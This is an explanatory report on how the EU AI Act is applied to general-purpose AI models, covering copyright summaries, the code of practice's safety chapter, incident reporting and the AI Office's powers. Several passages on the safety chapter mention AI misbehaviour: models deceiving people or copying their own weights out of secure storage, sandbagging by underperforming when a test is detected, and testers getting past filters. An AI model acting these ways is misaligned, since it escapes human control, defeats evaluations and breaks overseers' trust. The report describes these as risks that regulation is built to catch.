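*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, five months after the duty to publish them began. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since August 2025.

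The researchers built a list of 242 checks to judge the five. The checks cover whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and whether readers can find and understand it. General information about the provider and model accounts for 54 checks, scraped data for 46, and user data for only 14, which roughly reflects how little information the template requires about user data.

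The sample is so small that the detailed scores reflect a few conscientious developers more than the industry. The missing summaries are the more important result. Some of the updated models may have fallen under the August 2027 deadline for older models, so the missing summaries do not prove that every large provider was breaking the law, but that deadline probably does not explain all of them. A likelier reason is that the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026. Developers also already had weak documentation habits. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in which only 44.2% of models had a model card.

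The Commission's first formal requests for information, in the second half of 2026, also had a copyright strand.

### Is the summary detailed enough?

Copyright holders say the summary is too coarse to help them enforce their rights, and their strongest evidence is the template itself. In the example above, the list leaves out 4.5 million of the five million domains. These are the smallest ones, whose owners are least able to investigate for themselves. A publisher that finds its domain on the list learns that the provider took something from its site, but not which articles. Novelists and freelance photographers are worse off because their work mostly appears on other people's domains.

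The European Commission answers that the Act requires a summary. Under Recital 107, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed", so a list of every work would go beyond what the legislators agreed. In its notice, the Commission adds that copyright holders have other remedies. For example, a court can order a company to disclose information under Article 8 of the EU directive on enforcing intellectual property rights.

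This is a correct reading of the Act but less helpful as practical advice, because Article 8 applies once there are court proceedings about an infringement, and the request has to be justified. A small publisher needs some reason to suspect a particular developer before it pays a lawyer, and the summary was supposed to provide that reason.

Providers object that their choice of data is a trade secret. This is partly true, because developers compete over how they select, filter and combine data, and a rival could save a lot of money by copying a good method. The template therefore doesn't require providers to disclose the mix of sources or exact amounts. The information they must publish is mainly a list of websites, and a rival that crawls the web will already have found most of the large ones.

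The cost argument is stronger for small companies and for old datasets with poor records. It is a weak objection to naming more domains, because a provider has to rank all the domains it scraped to find the top 10%, so it already has the full list. The provider could let publishers enter their web address and learn whether it is on the list. The Commission's voluntary request mechanism comes close to this, and making it compulsory would help small publishers without revealing anything about how the provider combined its data. A compulsory mechanism would still not identify individual works or help with articles that the provider got through someone else's dataset.

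### Proposals for a presumption of use and for payment

The European Parliament wants to go much further. In a resolution of 10 March 2026 on copyright and generative AI, it called for itemised lists of the protected works used in training and payment for copyright holders. It also wanted EU copyright rules to apply to every model on the EU market, wherever it was trained, and the EU's intellectual property office to help manage opt-outs. The resolution does not bind the Commission, which alone can propose EU laws.

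The resolution also supports a rebuttable presumption of use. If a provider did not meet its transparency duties, a court would assume that it had trained on the claimant's work, and the provider would have to prove otherwise. At present the copyright holder has to prove use without seeing the data. Biga argues against both this presumption and requiring a licence for every work, because they would make training data harder to get. Proving that one article is absent from trillions of tokens could be expensive, particularly if copies exist at other web addresses. But providers could easily avoid the presumption by meeting their transparency duties, and it would have given the large developers a reason to publish their summaries before January 2026.

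An opt-out helps publishers get paid only if buyers need the content being withheld. Szpunar writes that his interpretation leaves publishers in "a strong bargaining position" because chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel, who studies competition law, disagrees. He argues that a publisher blocking Google's bots may lose the search traffic it depends on, while Google can base its answers on another newspaper. He counted 34 claims about markets in Szpunar's opinion and found that 18 cite no source. He also found that the opinion never mentions the five competition authorities that have examined dealings between Google and the press since 2020. His argument is more about chatbot answers than training, but a small newspaper that wants to sell a training licence has even less leverage, because any single website adds little to a model trained on millions of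 them.

The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of legal scholars, has therefore called for fair remuneration of authors and performers, even when a publisher has licensed their work to an AI company. It suggests a legal right to remuneration as one option. *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026), which addresses the Like Company case, warns that a licensing economy would not by itself solve the problems of consent and revenue sharing. For example, a newspaper group can sign a profitable deal with an AI company without getting its freelancers' consent or sharing the revenue with them.

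Biga replies to such proposals that there is a straightforward trade-off between easier access to data and larger payments to its owners, and that copyright still protects creators against infringing outputs. That protection helps the songwriters in the GEMA case, but not a translator whose texts improved a model's translations and never appear in its answers.

Current EU law leaves some room for payment schemes. A second opinion by Szpunar, of 19 November 2026, concerns a Belgian law that makes online services negotiate with press publishers under an authority's supervision. He considers this compatible with EU law in principle, as long as the publisher can still refuse the use or allow it for free and neither side has to sign a contract (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Opinion of the Advocate General at the Court*, 2026). A compulsory levy on AI training, which companies would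 pay whether or not a publisher had opted out, would not fit easily within those limits. It would probably require an amendment to the 2019 directive, which the Commission was due to review in 2026.

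## 2025 and 2026: safety duties for the most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties on top of those that every provider has. In Osborne Clarke's text of the article, such a provider must:

- evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave
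- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that could come from developing, releasing or using the model
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible ways to correct them
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

The article leaves open which risks to look for, how much risk is too much and how many days count as undue delay. Nine of the independent experts behind the code of practice, led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, addressed most of these questions in its Safety and Security chapter. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) considered the chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

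### The safety framework and the people responsible

Signatories start by writing a Safety and Security Framework, a document on how they manage systemic risk across all their models. It explains when they will test a model during development, how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards they will need as models become more dangerous. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of their models has reached. These forecasts may be the most useful part for the AI Office, because they give it time to prepare before there is a model to test.

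The framework also describes who is responsible for systemic risk. Under one arrangement that satisfies the chapter, a board committee oversees risk management, and the head of research or product manages the risks from day to day. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors that work and must not also run research or product development. An internal auditor tells the board whether the whole system is adequate. Separating the risk officer from product development makes sense because someone responsible for launching a model on time is badly placed to argue for a delay.

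Companies can choose a different structure if they still define these responsibilities clearly. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says this part of the commitment most needs clarifying. It gives companies a detailed checklist and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries.

### The four specified risks

Every signatory must examine four risks for every model with systemic risk:

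- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** The model makes it much easier to develop, obtain or use such weapons, makes an attack much worse, or contributes to an accident.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model, for example because it deceives them or copies itself.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding security flaws automatically and writing the code to exploit them.
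- **Harmful manipulation.** The model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people making important decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The chapter's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy and concentration of power. But because a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced models, a provider could argue that bias against older job applicants does not count, since much weaker models are biased too. The chapter is therefore likely to do more against weapons and cyberattacks than against everyday discrimination, which the EU addresses mainly through the rules for high-risk systems.

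For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. One might describe a biology student who uses the model for several weeks to get past laboratory steps that normally require an expert. Testers use the scenario to decide what to measure, which in this case is how much further students get with the model than without it.

### Evaluations and acceptance criteria

Signatories combine test results with other evidence, such as past incidents and expert interviews, to estimate how likely and severe each harm would be. They can express the estimate in numbers or in words such as "moderate".

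The chapter requires evaluators to have relevant expertise, enough computing power and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Besides fixed tests, they must do open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

Testers must also try to get the model's best performance, and must be at least as good at this as the criminals in the scenario would be. A tester who asks one simple question may conclude that a model cannot write an exploit, while a criminal who retrains it and gives it extra tools succeeds within a week. Testers must also reduce the chance of sandbagging, where the model deliberately does badly because it has detected the test.

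The company then compares the results with its acceptance criteria. For the four specified risks these must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. The chapter contains no ready-made tiers. For cyber offence, a company might write these:

| Invented tier | What the model can do | What the company requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help an expert work faster | Ordinary monitoring |
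| 2 | Let a beginner exploit known flaws | Training to refuse, and filters on requests and answers |
| 3 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in business software | The tier 2 measures, plus full access only for vetted users |
| 4 | Break into well-defended infrastructure without help | No release |

The company has to leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards, and for improvements in the model after testing. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Because this commitment covers development, a company may have to stop in the middle of training.

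### Safeguards and security goals

The chapter lists possible safeguards but lets companies choose among them. They can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse some requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or expand access gradually. The safeguards must withstand attempts to get around them, and companies must take into account how they release the model. For example, filters on a company's own servers don't work once anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computer.

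Companies must also protect their models from theft. They set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop. At a minimum, these include insiders and non-state groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who already have their own attack infrastructure and spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The experts counted AI models that try to steal their own weights as insiders. The chapter does not name foreign intelligence services, but a company must add any other attackers it expects, which for the leading developers surely include some governments.

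To meet the goal, companies encrypt the weights, record every device that stores them, run background checks on staff who can access them, and isolate models from other systems. They can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

The code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than some model that anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. Article 55 of the Act contains no such exemption, so a signatory that relied on the code's exemption could in principle still face questions about whether its security was adequate under the Act.

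### What the AI Office receives before and after release

The Safety and Security Model Report is the main document the AI Office gets about a particular model. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The report describes the model, the tests and their results, the safeguards and their limits, and the security measures. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the Office can see what the model did as well as how it scored. The company also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

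The public gets much less information, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and can remove sensitive commercial information from them.

Independent external evaluators must test the model before release, alongside the company's own testers, with some exceptions. After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, to that version's written reasoning if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, or delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. These conditions protect outside researchers well, but the company writes the selection criteria and chooses the evaluators.

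### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems. The chapter adapts the definition to models and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of the weights and cases where a model copies its own weights out of secure storage.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
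| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines also apply if the company has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model was involved. They run from the day it becomes aware of the involvement, and it can miss them only in exceptional circumstances.

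Suppose criminals use a model to break into a hospital's network on 1 March. The model's provider reads about the attack on 3 March but sees no sign until 20 March that the criminals used its model. It then has until 25 March to report the breach, or until 22 March if the hospital counts as critical infrastructure and the attack caused it serious and irreversible disruption.

A company that monitors its model badly therefore gets more time than one that monitors it well. The chapter partly corrects this by requiring signatories to search police reports, news, social media and incident databases, and to tell users and customers how to report problems.

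A company sends its first report on an incident to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response, but the root cause analysis can come later. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

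A company does not have to file an incident report for a near miss, such as when a firewall stops a model's attempt to copy its weights to an outside server. But it may have to update its Model Report, because the attempt could undermine the company's argument that the risk of losing control was acceptable.

### An example from planned training to a later update

Suppose the Californian company from the earlier examples has signed the code and decides on 11 January 2027 to train its first model above the systemic-risk threshold. It plans to use 6 × 10^25 FLOP and to release the model in the EU that September.

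| Date | What the company does | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| By 25 January 2027 | Notifies the Commission that the model will pass the threshold | The notification, with an estimate of training compute |
| By 22 February | Approves its safety framework | The unredacted framework, within five business days |
| March to June | Trains the model and runs short tests along the way | Nothing, unless it asks |
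| July to early September | Runs the full risk assessment, has outsiders test the model and adds safeguards | Nothing, unless it asks |
| 13 September | Releases the model | The Model Report, or an interim report and the full one by 4 October |
| 17 January 2028 | Releases an update that lets the model operate a user's computer | The updated report, within five business days of its approval |
| By July 2028 | Reviews the assessment again if the model is still among its most capable | Another updated report |
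| By 13 September 2028 | Checks whether the framework is adequate and whether it has followed it | The framework, if it changes |

During training, the company runs automated tests each time it has used another quarter of the planned compute. At the halfway point, the model scores higher than expected on hacking tasks. The company immediately starts looking for external evaluators instead of waiting until July, and confirms that its security is good enough for a model this capable.

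In July the testers find that the model, without safeguards, can exploit unknown flaws in business software. This puts it in tier 3 of the invented table above. The company trains the model to refuse requests for such exploits, adds filters, and reserves full access for vetted security firms. The company must then repeat the assessment, with testers trying to get past the new safeguards. They find two ways around the filters, and the company closes both before deciding that the remaining risk is acceptable.

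The AI Office does not have to approve the release, and it may first see the Model Report on the day the model goes on sale. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, but the company must still send an interim report explaining why it went ahead. Advanced models must be evaluated before they reach the EU market, as Virkkunen said in July 2026 in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, and Article 55 requires the provider to do the evaluation.

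The January update requires a new full assessment because giving a model new tools can materially change its capabilities. The company can reuse earlier results that are still valid. It must finish the assessment and the updated report before it releases the change, but it may send the report to the Office afterwards. If the company approves the report on Friday 14 January and releases the update the following Monday, the report can arrive as late as 21 January. An update that only improved the model's Danish would probably need no new assessment.

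### Studies of companies' safety frameworks

Many developers had safety frameworks before they were required to. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The frameworks varied in scope and detail, and many did not connect what a model could do with the harm it might cause. The report also cites a study of how well companies had kept earlier voluntary promises, which found that companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. This suggests that the chapter's security measures are needed, though signing a code does not guarantee that a company will follow it.

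*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety measures in the code's third draft with what leading companies had already promised or were already doing. The comparison can show whether a measure has a precedent in the industry, but not whether companies do what their documents promise. Its findings also have to be matched to the final version of the safety chapter, which has fewer commitments than the draft.

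*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) later scored 12 of the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks and organise responsibility for them, and drew on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored low. The researchers found many commitments so vague that readers could not predict what a company would do, judge whether its planned response was adequate, or tell later whether it had kept its word. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation.

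The low scores do not show that a company breaks the code, because the researchers did not score companies against it. A company might also give the AI Office more detail than it publishes. But the vagueness the researchers describe would also be a serious problem under the chapter, which requires measurable tiers for the four specified risks.

*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that providers' biological evaluations are hard to compare because they use different test methods, baselines and reporting formats. Most evaluations have also focused on the standard public version of a model, with less consistent attention to versions for vetted users, which may have fewer restrictions. The paper makes nine recommendations, including that providers evaluate the biological risks of programmes that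 give vetted users access to these versions.

Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, just before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work followed the code. Such statements help show how a company interprets the code, but they are weak evidence of how well it complies.

### The Commission's meetings on evaluation methods

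The AI Office discusses the chapter with providers in the signatory taskforce. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Office presented ways to analyse how people use a model after release and feed the results into the risk assessment. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* summarises the discussion. Data on real use can show risks that pre-release tests miss, such as users finding a way around the safeguards.

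The meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' frameworks. If a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe model, such a clause lets a company argue that its own model adds little danger and go ahead when it would otherwise have waited. According to CADE, the AI Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

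The Commission has taken other questions about evaluation to outside experts. Its notice *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop report on how qualified and independent external evaluators need to be. In another notice, *Call for participants*, the Commission asks experts for input on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. The term suggests evaluators who work inside the company. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed something similar, with EU safety teams in the leading developers' offices.

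The Commission also wants to be able to do more testing itself. In her July remarks, Virkkunen announced a call for proposals to increase the EU's capacity to evaluate AI, especially for cybersecurity. The added capacity is meant to be in operation by 2027. She also promised a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity by the end of 2026.

### Companies set their own level of acceptable risk

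Critics object that signatories write their own risk tiers and then decide whether their models pass. Neither the Act nor the code sets a maximum acceptable risk, such as a limit on the probability that a model helps someone carry out a biological attack. Two companies with equally dangerous models could both follow their own frameworks, yet one might release its model and the other withhold it.

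Martino Lena extends the criticism to testing. Providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and she argues that they do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The problem is smaller for signatories than she suggests, because they must justify their acceptance criteria in the framework, explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed, and keep a record of key decisions for the AI Office. The public sees a summary at most, so her proposal would help outside researchers more than it would help the Office.

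The main argument against setting a maximum risk level is that nobody could have written a sensible one in 2025. A legal limit of one in a million per year would mean little if two competent teams estimated the same model's risk at one in a thousand and one in a billion. The chapter also restricts companies' freedom by requiring their criteria to be "appropriate". The glossary defines this as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so the AI Office could reject a criterion that was plainly too lax.

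This reply explains why the experts left the decision to companies, but it doesn't justify keeping it with them. A company that has spent billions on a model has a strong incentive to write risk tiers that allow its release. Marginal-risk clauses make this worse, since two rivals could each cite the other's release to justify going ahead. The AI Office receives every signatory's framework, so it is well placed to compare the tiers and recommend common minimum standards for them, starting with biological and cyber risks.

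### The exceptions to external evaluation

A signatory can skip external evaluation before release if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if the signatory searches early but finds no qualified evaluator. To meet the first condition, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests, apart from small differences that do not materially increase the risk, and the signatory must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. For the second, the chapter gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search.

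The exception for similar models seems reasonable, because repeating every test for a slightly smaller version of a known model would waste evaluators' scarce time. Its weakness is that a model released before 10 July 2025 can serve as the reference without having had the full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This will matter less each year, since a new model that only matches one from early 2025 is unlikely to be among the most dangerous.

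The exception for failed searches is easier to abuse. Four weeks is a short time for a specialist team to see a call, apply and rearrange its work. A company could also set confidentiality conditions so strict that few evaluators would accept them. The chapter requires a company without external evaluators to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The company must also justify the gap in its Model Report, though one in a hurry to release its model can probably do so.

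Article 55 does not mention external evaluators, so even with these exceptions signatories have promised more than the article expressly requires. Clearer qualifications for evaluators would make it harder for a company to use the failed-search exception by claiming that nobody suitable had applied. The AI Office could also keep a list of qualified teams.

### Cost and the limits of evaluation science

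The duties are expensive because they require specialist staff, weeks of testing for each major release, strong security and a new report at least every six months for a company's most capable models. The chapter's chairs wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, but they warned that the compute threshold might soon cover many more.

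The chapter lets small and medium-sized companies write shorter reports, and the AI Office may help them with external evaluation. Any company can cover several closely related models in one report and reuse assessments that are still valid. For OpenAI or Google, complying costs little compared with training a leading model. The complaint about cost is much stronger for a company whose model is three years behind the best ones, and raising the threshold would help that company more than weakening the chapter would.

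A harder objection is that the law requires evaluations that nobody yet knows how to do well. Article 55 refers to standardised protocols, but GovAI's findings suggest that providers have no common standard even for biological risk, which they have been testing for years. Manipulation is probably even harder to evaluate, because researchers can measure whether a chatbot changes a few hundred volunteers' opinions in an hour but cannot ethically test whether it could mislead an electorate over several months. Tests for loss of control are unreliable if the model can detect that it is being tested.

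The chapter calls for safety margins partly because tests can miss abilities, and it invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. The chairs also wanted the AI Office to keep adding guidance as methods improve. Waiting for mature methods would have left companies without safety duties while their models became more capable, and with less reason to develop the methods.

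If testers get a model to design a working exploit, the company has strong evidence that the model is dangerous. If they fail, the model may be harmless, but the testers may also have lacked time or skill, or the model may have performed below its ability. Companies need tests that find no danger to justify a release, so the AI Office has most reason to question a Model Report when the test results are reassuring.

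## July 2026: the amendment that widened the AI Office's powers over AI systems

If a chatbot conceals from users that they are talking to a machine, its provider breaks the AI Act's rules for AI systems, so the Commission's exclusive power over general-purpose models does not cover the breach. The original Article 75(1) partly filled this gap by giving the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over a system when the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model it was based on.

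The article did not make these powers exclusive, so a national authority might have investigated the same chatbot. A company might also have avoided the Office's supervision by releasing its chatbot through a subsidiary. It was also unclear whether the Office could fine anyone for breaking the rules for AI systems, because Article 99 left those fines mostly to the member states.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council used the Digital Omnibus on AI to rewrite Article 75 of the AI Act. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules and ended the Commission's power to approve codes of practice. The amendment entered into force on 27 July. The AI Office's new powers apply from 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)*.

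### Which systems the AI Office supervises

The AI Office now has exclusive competence over two kinds of AI system. Under Article 75(1)(a), it supervises systems based on a general-purpose model if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the model. Under Article 75(1)(b), it supervises any system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine, regardless of who developed the model. The Commission has designated these platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act because of their size.

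National authorities keep some of the systems that would otherwise fall under point (a):

| Exception | Example |
|---|---|
| Products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I | Diagnostic software in a medical device |
| Critical infrastructure | A safety system for an electricity grid |
| Systems provided by law enforcement or border authorities | A police force's own tool for analysing evidence |
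| Systems provided by financial institutions, where Article 74(6) makes their financial supervisor responsible | A bank's own credit-scoring tool |
| Administration of justice | A tool that helps judges research and apply the law |

The exceptions for police, border authorities and banks are narrower than they look. For police, the legal text mentions only systems that the authorities themselves provide, although CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) describes the exception as covering AI "used for law enforcement". Point (a) also applies only if the same provider or group developed the model. Read literally, the exception therefore matters only to a police force that developed its own general-purpose model, and few if any have done so. If the Californian company from the earlier examples sells the police a tool for analysing evidence, the AI Office supervises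 the company.

None of the exceptions apply to point (b), so a credit-scoring tool that is part of a very large online marketplace appears to fall under the AI Office even if a bank provides it.

The Office's exclusive competence covers a system's provider, and covers a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. National authorities supervise all other deployers, including the police force that buys the Californian company's tool. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, still supervises the AI systems those institutions use.

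### Four cases

| System | Who supervises its provider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Californian company's own chatbot | AI Office | The same company developed the model and the system |
| The recruitment firm's ranking tool, based on the company's model | National authority | Separate companies developed the model and the system |
| The Californian company's research tool for judges | National authority | The exception for the administration of justice |
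| An assistant inside a very large social network | AI Office | The rule on platforms, whoever developed the model |

In every case, the Commission still supervises the general-purpose model itself.

If the Californian company bought the recruitment firm, the two would belong to the same group, and the AI Office would take over supervision of the ranking tool even if the software stayed the same. The group rule prevents companies from choosing their supervisor by setting up a subsidiary, but a takeover can also move a system away from the authority familiar with it.

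Who supervises the judges' tool depends on its intended purpose. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems meant to help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. A tool that only schedules hearings is not on the list, so the AI Office would supervise it. If a judge used the company's ordinary chatbot for legal research, the Office would remain responsible for the chatbot, while a national authority would supervise the court that deployed it.

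If the social network bought its assistant ready-made from another company, the AI Office supervises the supplier and a national authority supervises the network as a deployer, unless the network puts its own name on the assistant, which makes it the provider.

Very large platforms must already assess and reduce their risks under the Digital Services Act. Recital 32 of the amendment makes those assessments the starting point for examining AI on a platform, though the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. Under the same recital, officials need the company's agreement to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other. That requirement weakens one of the main arguments for having the Commission supervise both the platforms and the AI on them.

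### How the Office investigates a system

Until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, the Office will use these powers mainly to enforce the bans on certain AI practices and the transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes. Its powers over models come from other articles and have a separate procedure.

Suppose a user complains in 2027 that the Californian company's chatbot pretends to be human. Before opening an investigation, the AI Office can ask the company for information. The company may decline to answer a "simple request", but risks a fine if it gives a false or misleading answer. If the Office requests the information by formal decision, the company has to answer. The Office can also order the company to provide access to the chatbot, explain how it works and keep relevant documents.

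If the AI Office has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it can open an investigation and must tell the company about it. It can inspect the company remotely or on site. Its officials may enter the company's business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can't enter premises outside the EU, so they could search the company's Dublin office but not its headquarters in California.

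Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the AI Office has to apply for it. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the Office suspects a breach and how serious the suspected breach is. But the judge cannot demand the case file or decide whether the investigation is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on whether the Office's decision is lawful.

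### Commitments, fines and orders

The company can offer commitments to end the case, such as adding a clear notice at the start of every conversation. If the Office accepts them, it makes them legally binding and closes the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments, the facts change materially or the company gave incomplete or false information.

Otherwise the Office sends the company its preliminary findings, including the measures it is considering. The company can defend itself and see the file, except for confidential information and internal documents. If the Office then finds a breach, it can fine the company and order it to correct the breach within a reasonable time.

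The maximum fine is 7% of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million for a banned practice, 3% or €15 million for other breaches, and 1% or €7.5 million for giving misleading information. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized companies.

The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company obeys. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, could owe up to €5 million a day. These penalties may worry a large company more than a single fine, because the total grows with each day of delay.

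The Office can take a system off the market, but it must first notify the authority in each country affected. It has five years to act after a breach ends, and it must publish its decisions on commitments and breaches. A company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Assessment before sale and requests from national authorities

Providers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance. On the Act's list of high-risk uses, only biometric systems, such as those that recognise emotions, can need an outside body to assess them before they go on sale. Under recital 35 and the new Article 75(1e), the Commission is responsible for this pre-market conformity assessment if the AI Office supervises the system. The Commission must give the work to a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a member state, and the provider pays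 for it.

A provider of a high-risk system that the Office supervises also reports serious incidents to the Office, which passes the information to the national authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based.

National authorities can ask the Office to take up a case. An authority must name the company, describe the facts and give good reasons for suspecting a breach. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, saying either that it intends to act or why it won't. If it takes the case, it must keep the authority informed of major developments and the outcome. The Office can also ask national authorities to investigate on its behalf in their own countries.

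### Article 64(3) and the Office's staff

Under the new Article 64(3), the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources to effectively perform its duties". The clause sets no staff number, and its opening words, "Without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", leave the amount to the EU's annual budget negotiations. It gives Members of the European Parliament a useful argument in those negotiations, but it would be hard to enforce. Recital 29 is a little more specific, calling for enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

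The Commission estimated in its proposal that the AI Office would need 53 full-time staff for its additional work, which included running an EU-level sandbox where companies can test new systems under supervision before release. It planned to recruit 38 people and move 15 within the Office, though it acknowledged that existing staff were already fully occupied with implementing the Act. The 38 recruits would equal more than a quarter of the roughly 140 people who now work there.

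The estimate is rough because legislators later added group companies to the Office's responsibilities and removed some sectors. Still, the Office now supervises a large number of products as well as models, and the time its officials spend investigating chatbots is time they can't spend reading Safety and Security Model Reports.

### The Commission's proposal of November 2025

The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025 as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The most urgent part postponed the high-risk rules, because technical standards were late and many member states had not yet appointed their authorities. The proposal also reduced companies' duties to train their staff in AI and gave mid-sized companies some of the advantages that small ones already had.

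Centralised supervision accounted for almost none of the projected savings. The Commission estimated total savings of up to €429.5 million a year, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a European Parliament briefing (Niestadt, 2026). Changes to staff training, the high-risk deadlines and the rules for mid-sized companies accounted for up to €429.25 million of that.

As with models, the Commission wanted to centralise supervision mainly because expertise was scarce and decisions might conflict. The AI Office could also use what it learned from evaluating a model when it examined the same company's products. The Commission also pointed to its experience enforcing the Digital Services Act. But it carried out no impact assessment, calling the changes "technical in nature", so it did not formally compare its plan with alternatives such as joint teams of national investigators.

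The proposal already included the rule on large platforms and an exception for regulated products. But it left the AI Office's enforcement powers, including the power to fine, to a later implementing act, so the Commission would have drafted the powers of its own office.

### What the Council and Parliament changed

The governments accepted central supervision but wanted to keep sensitive areas under national control. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), an explanatory note of 6 March, describes a draft compromise that extended the exceptions to cover law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions. The draft also wrote more of the Office's powers and companies' procedural rights into the law, following the model of the Digital Services Act. According to Mondaq, the Council also wanted an exception for critical infrastructure and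 a judge's permission for inspections where national law requires it.

The Council agreed its position on 13 March. Two parliamentary committees adopted theirs on 18 March, and the full Parliament backed it on 26 March by 569 votes to 45 (MLex, 2026). Both institutions wanted to include companies in the same group and to keep some systems under national supervision. Parliament also added a requirement for adequate staff, money and technical resources, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

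Negotiations began on the day of the plenary vote, with a target date of 28 April. Time was short because the high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August without an amendment. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May that kept the main national exceptions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026). Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June.

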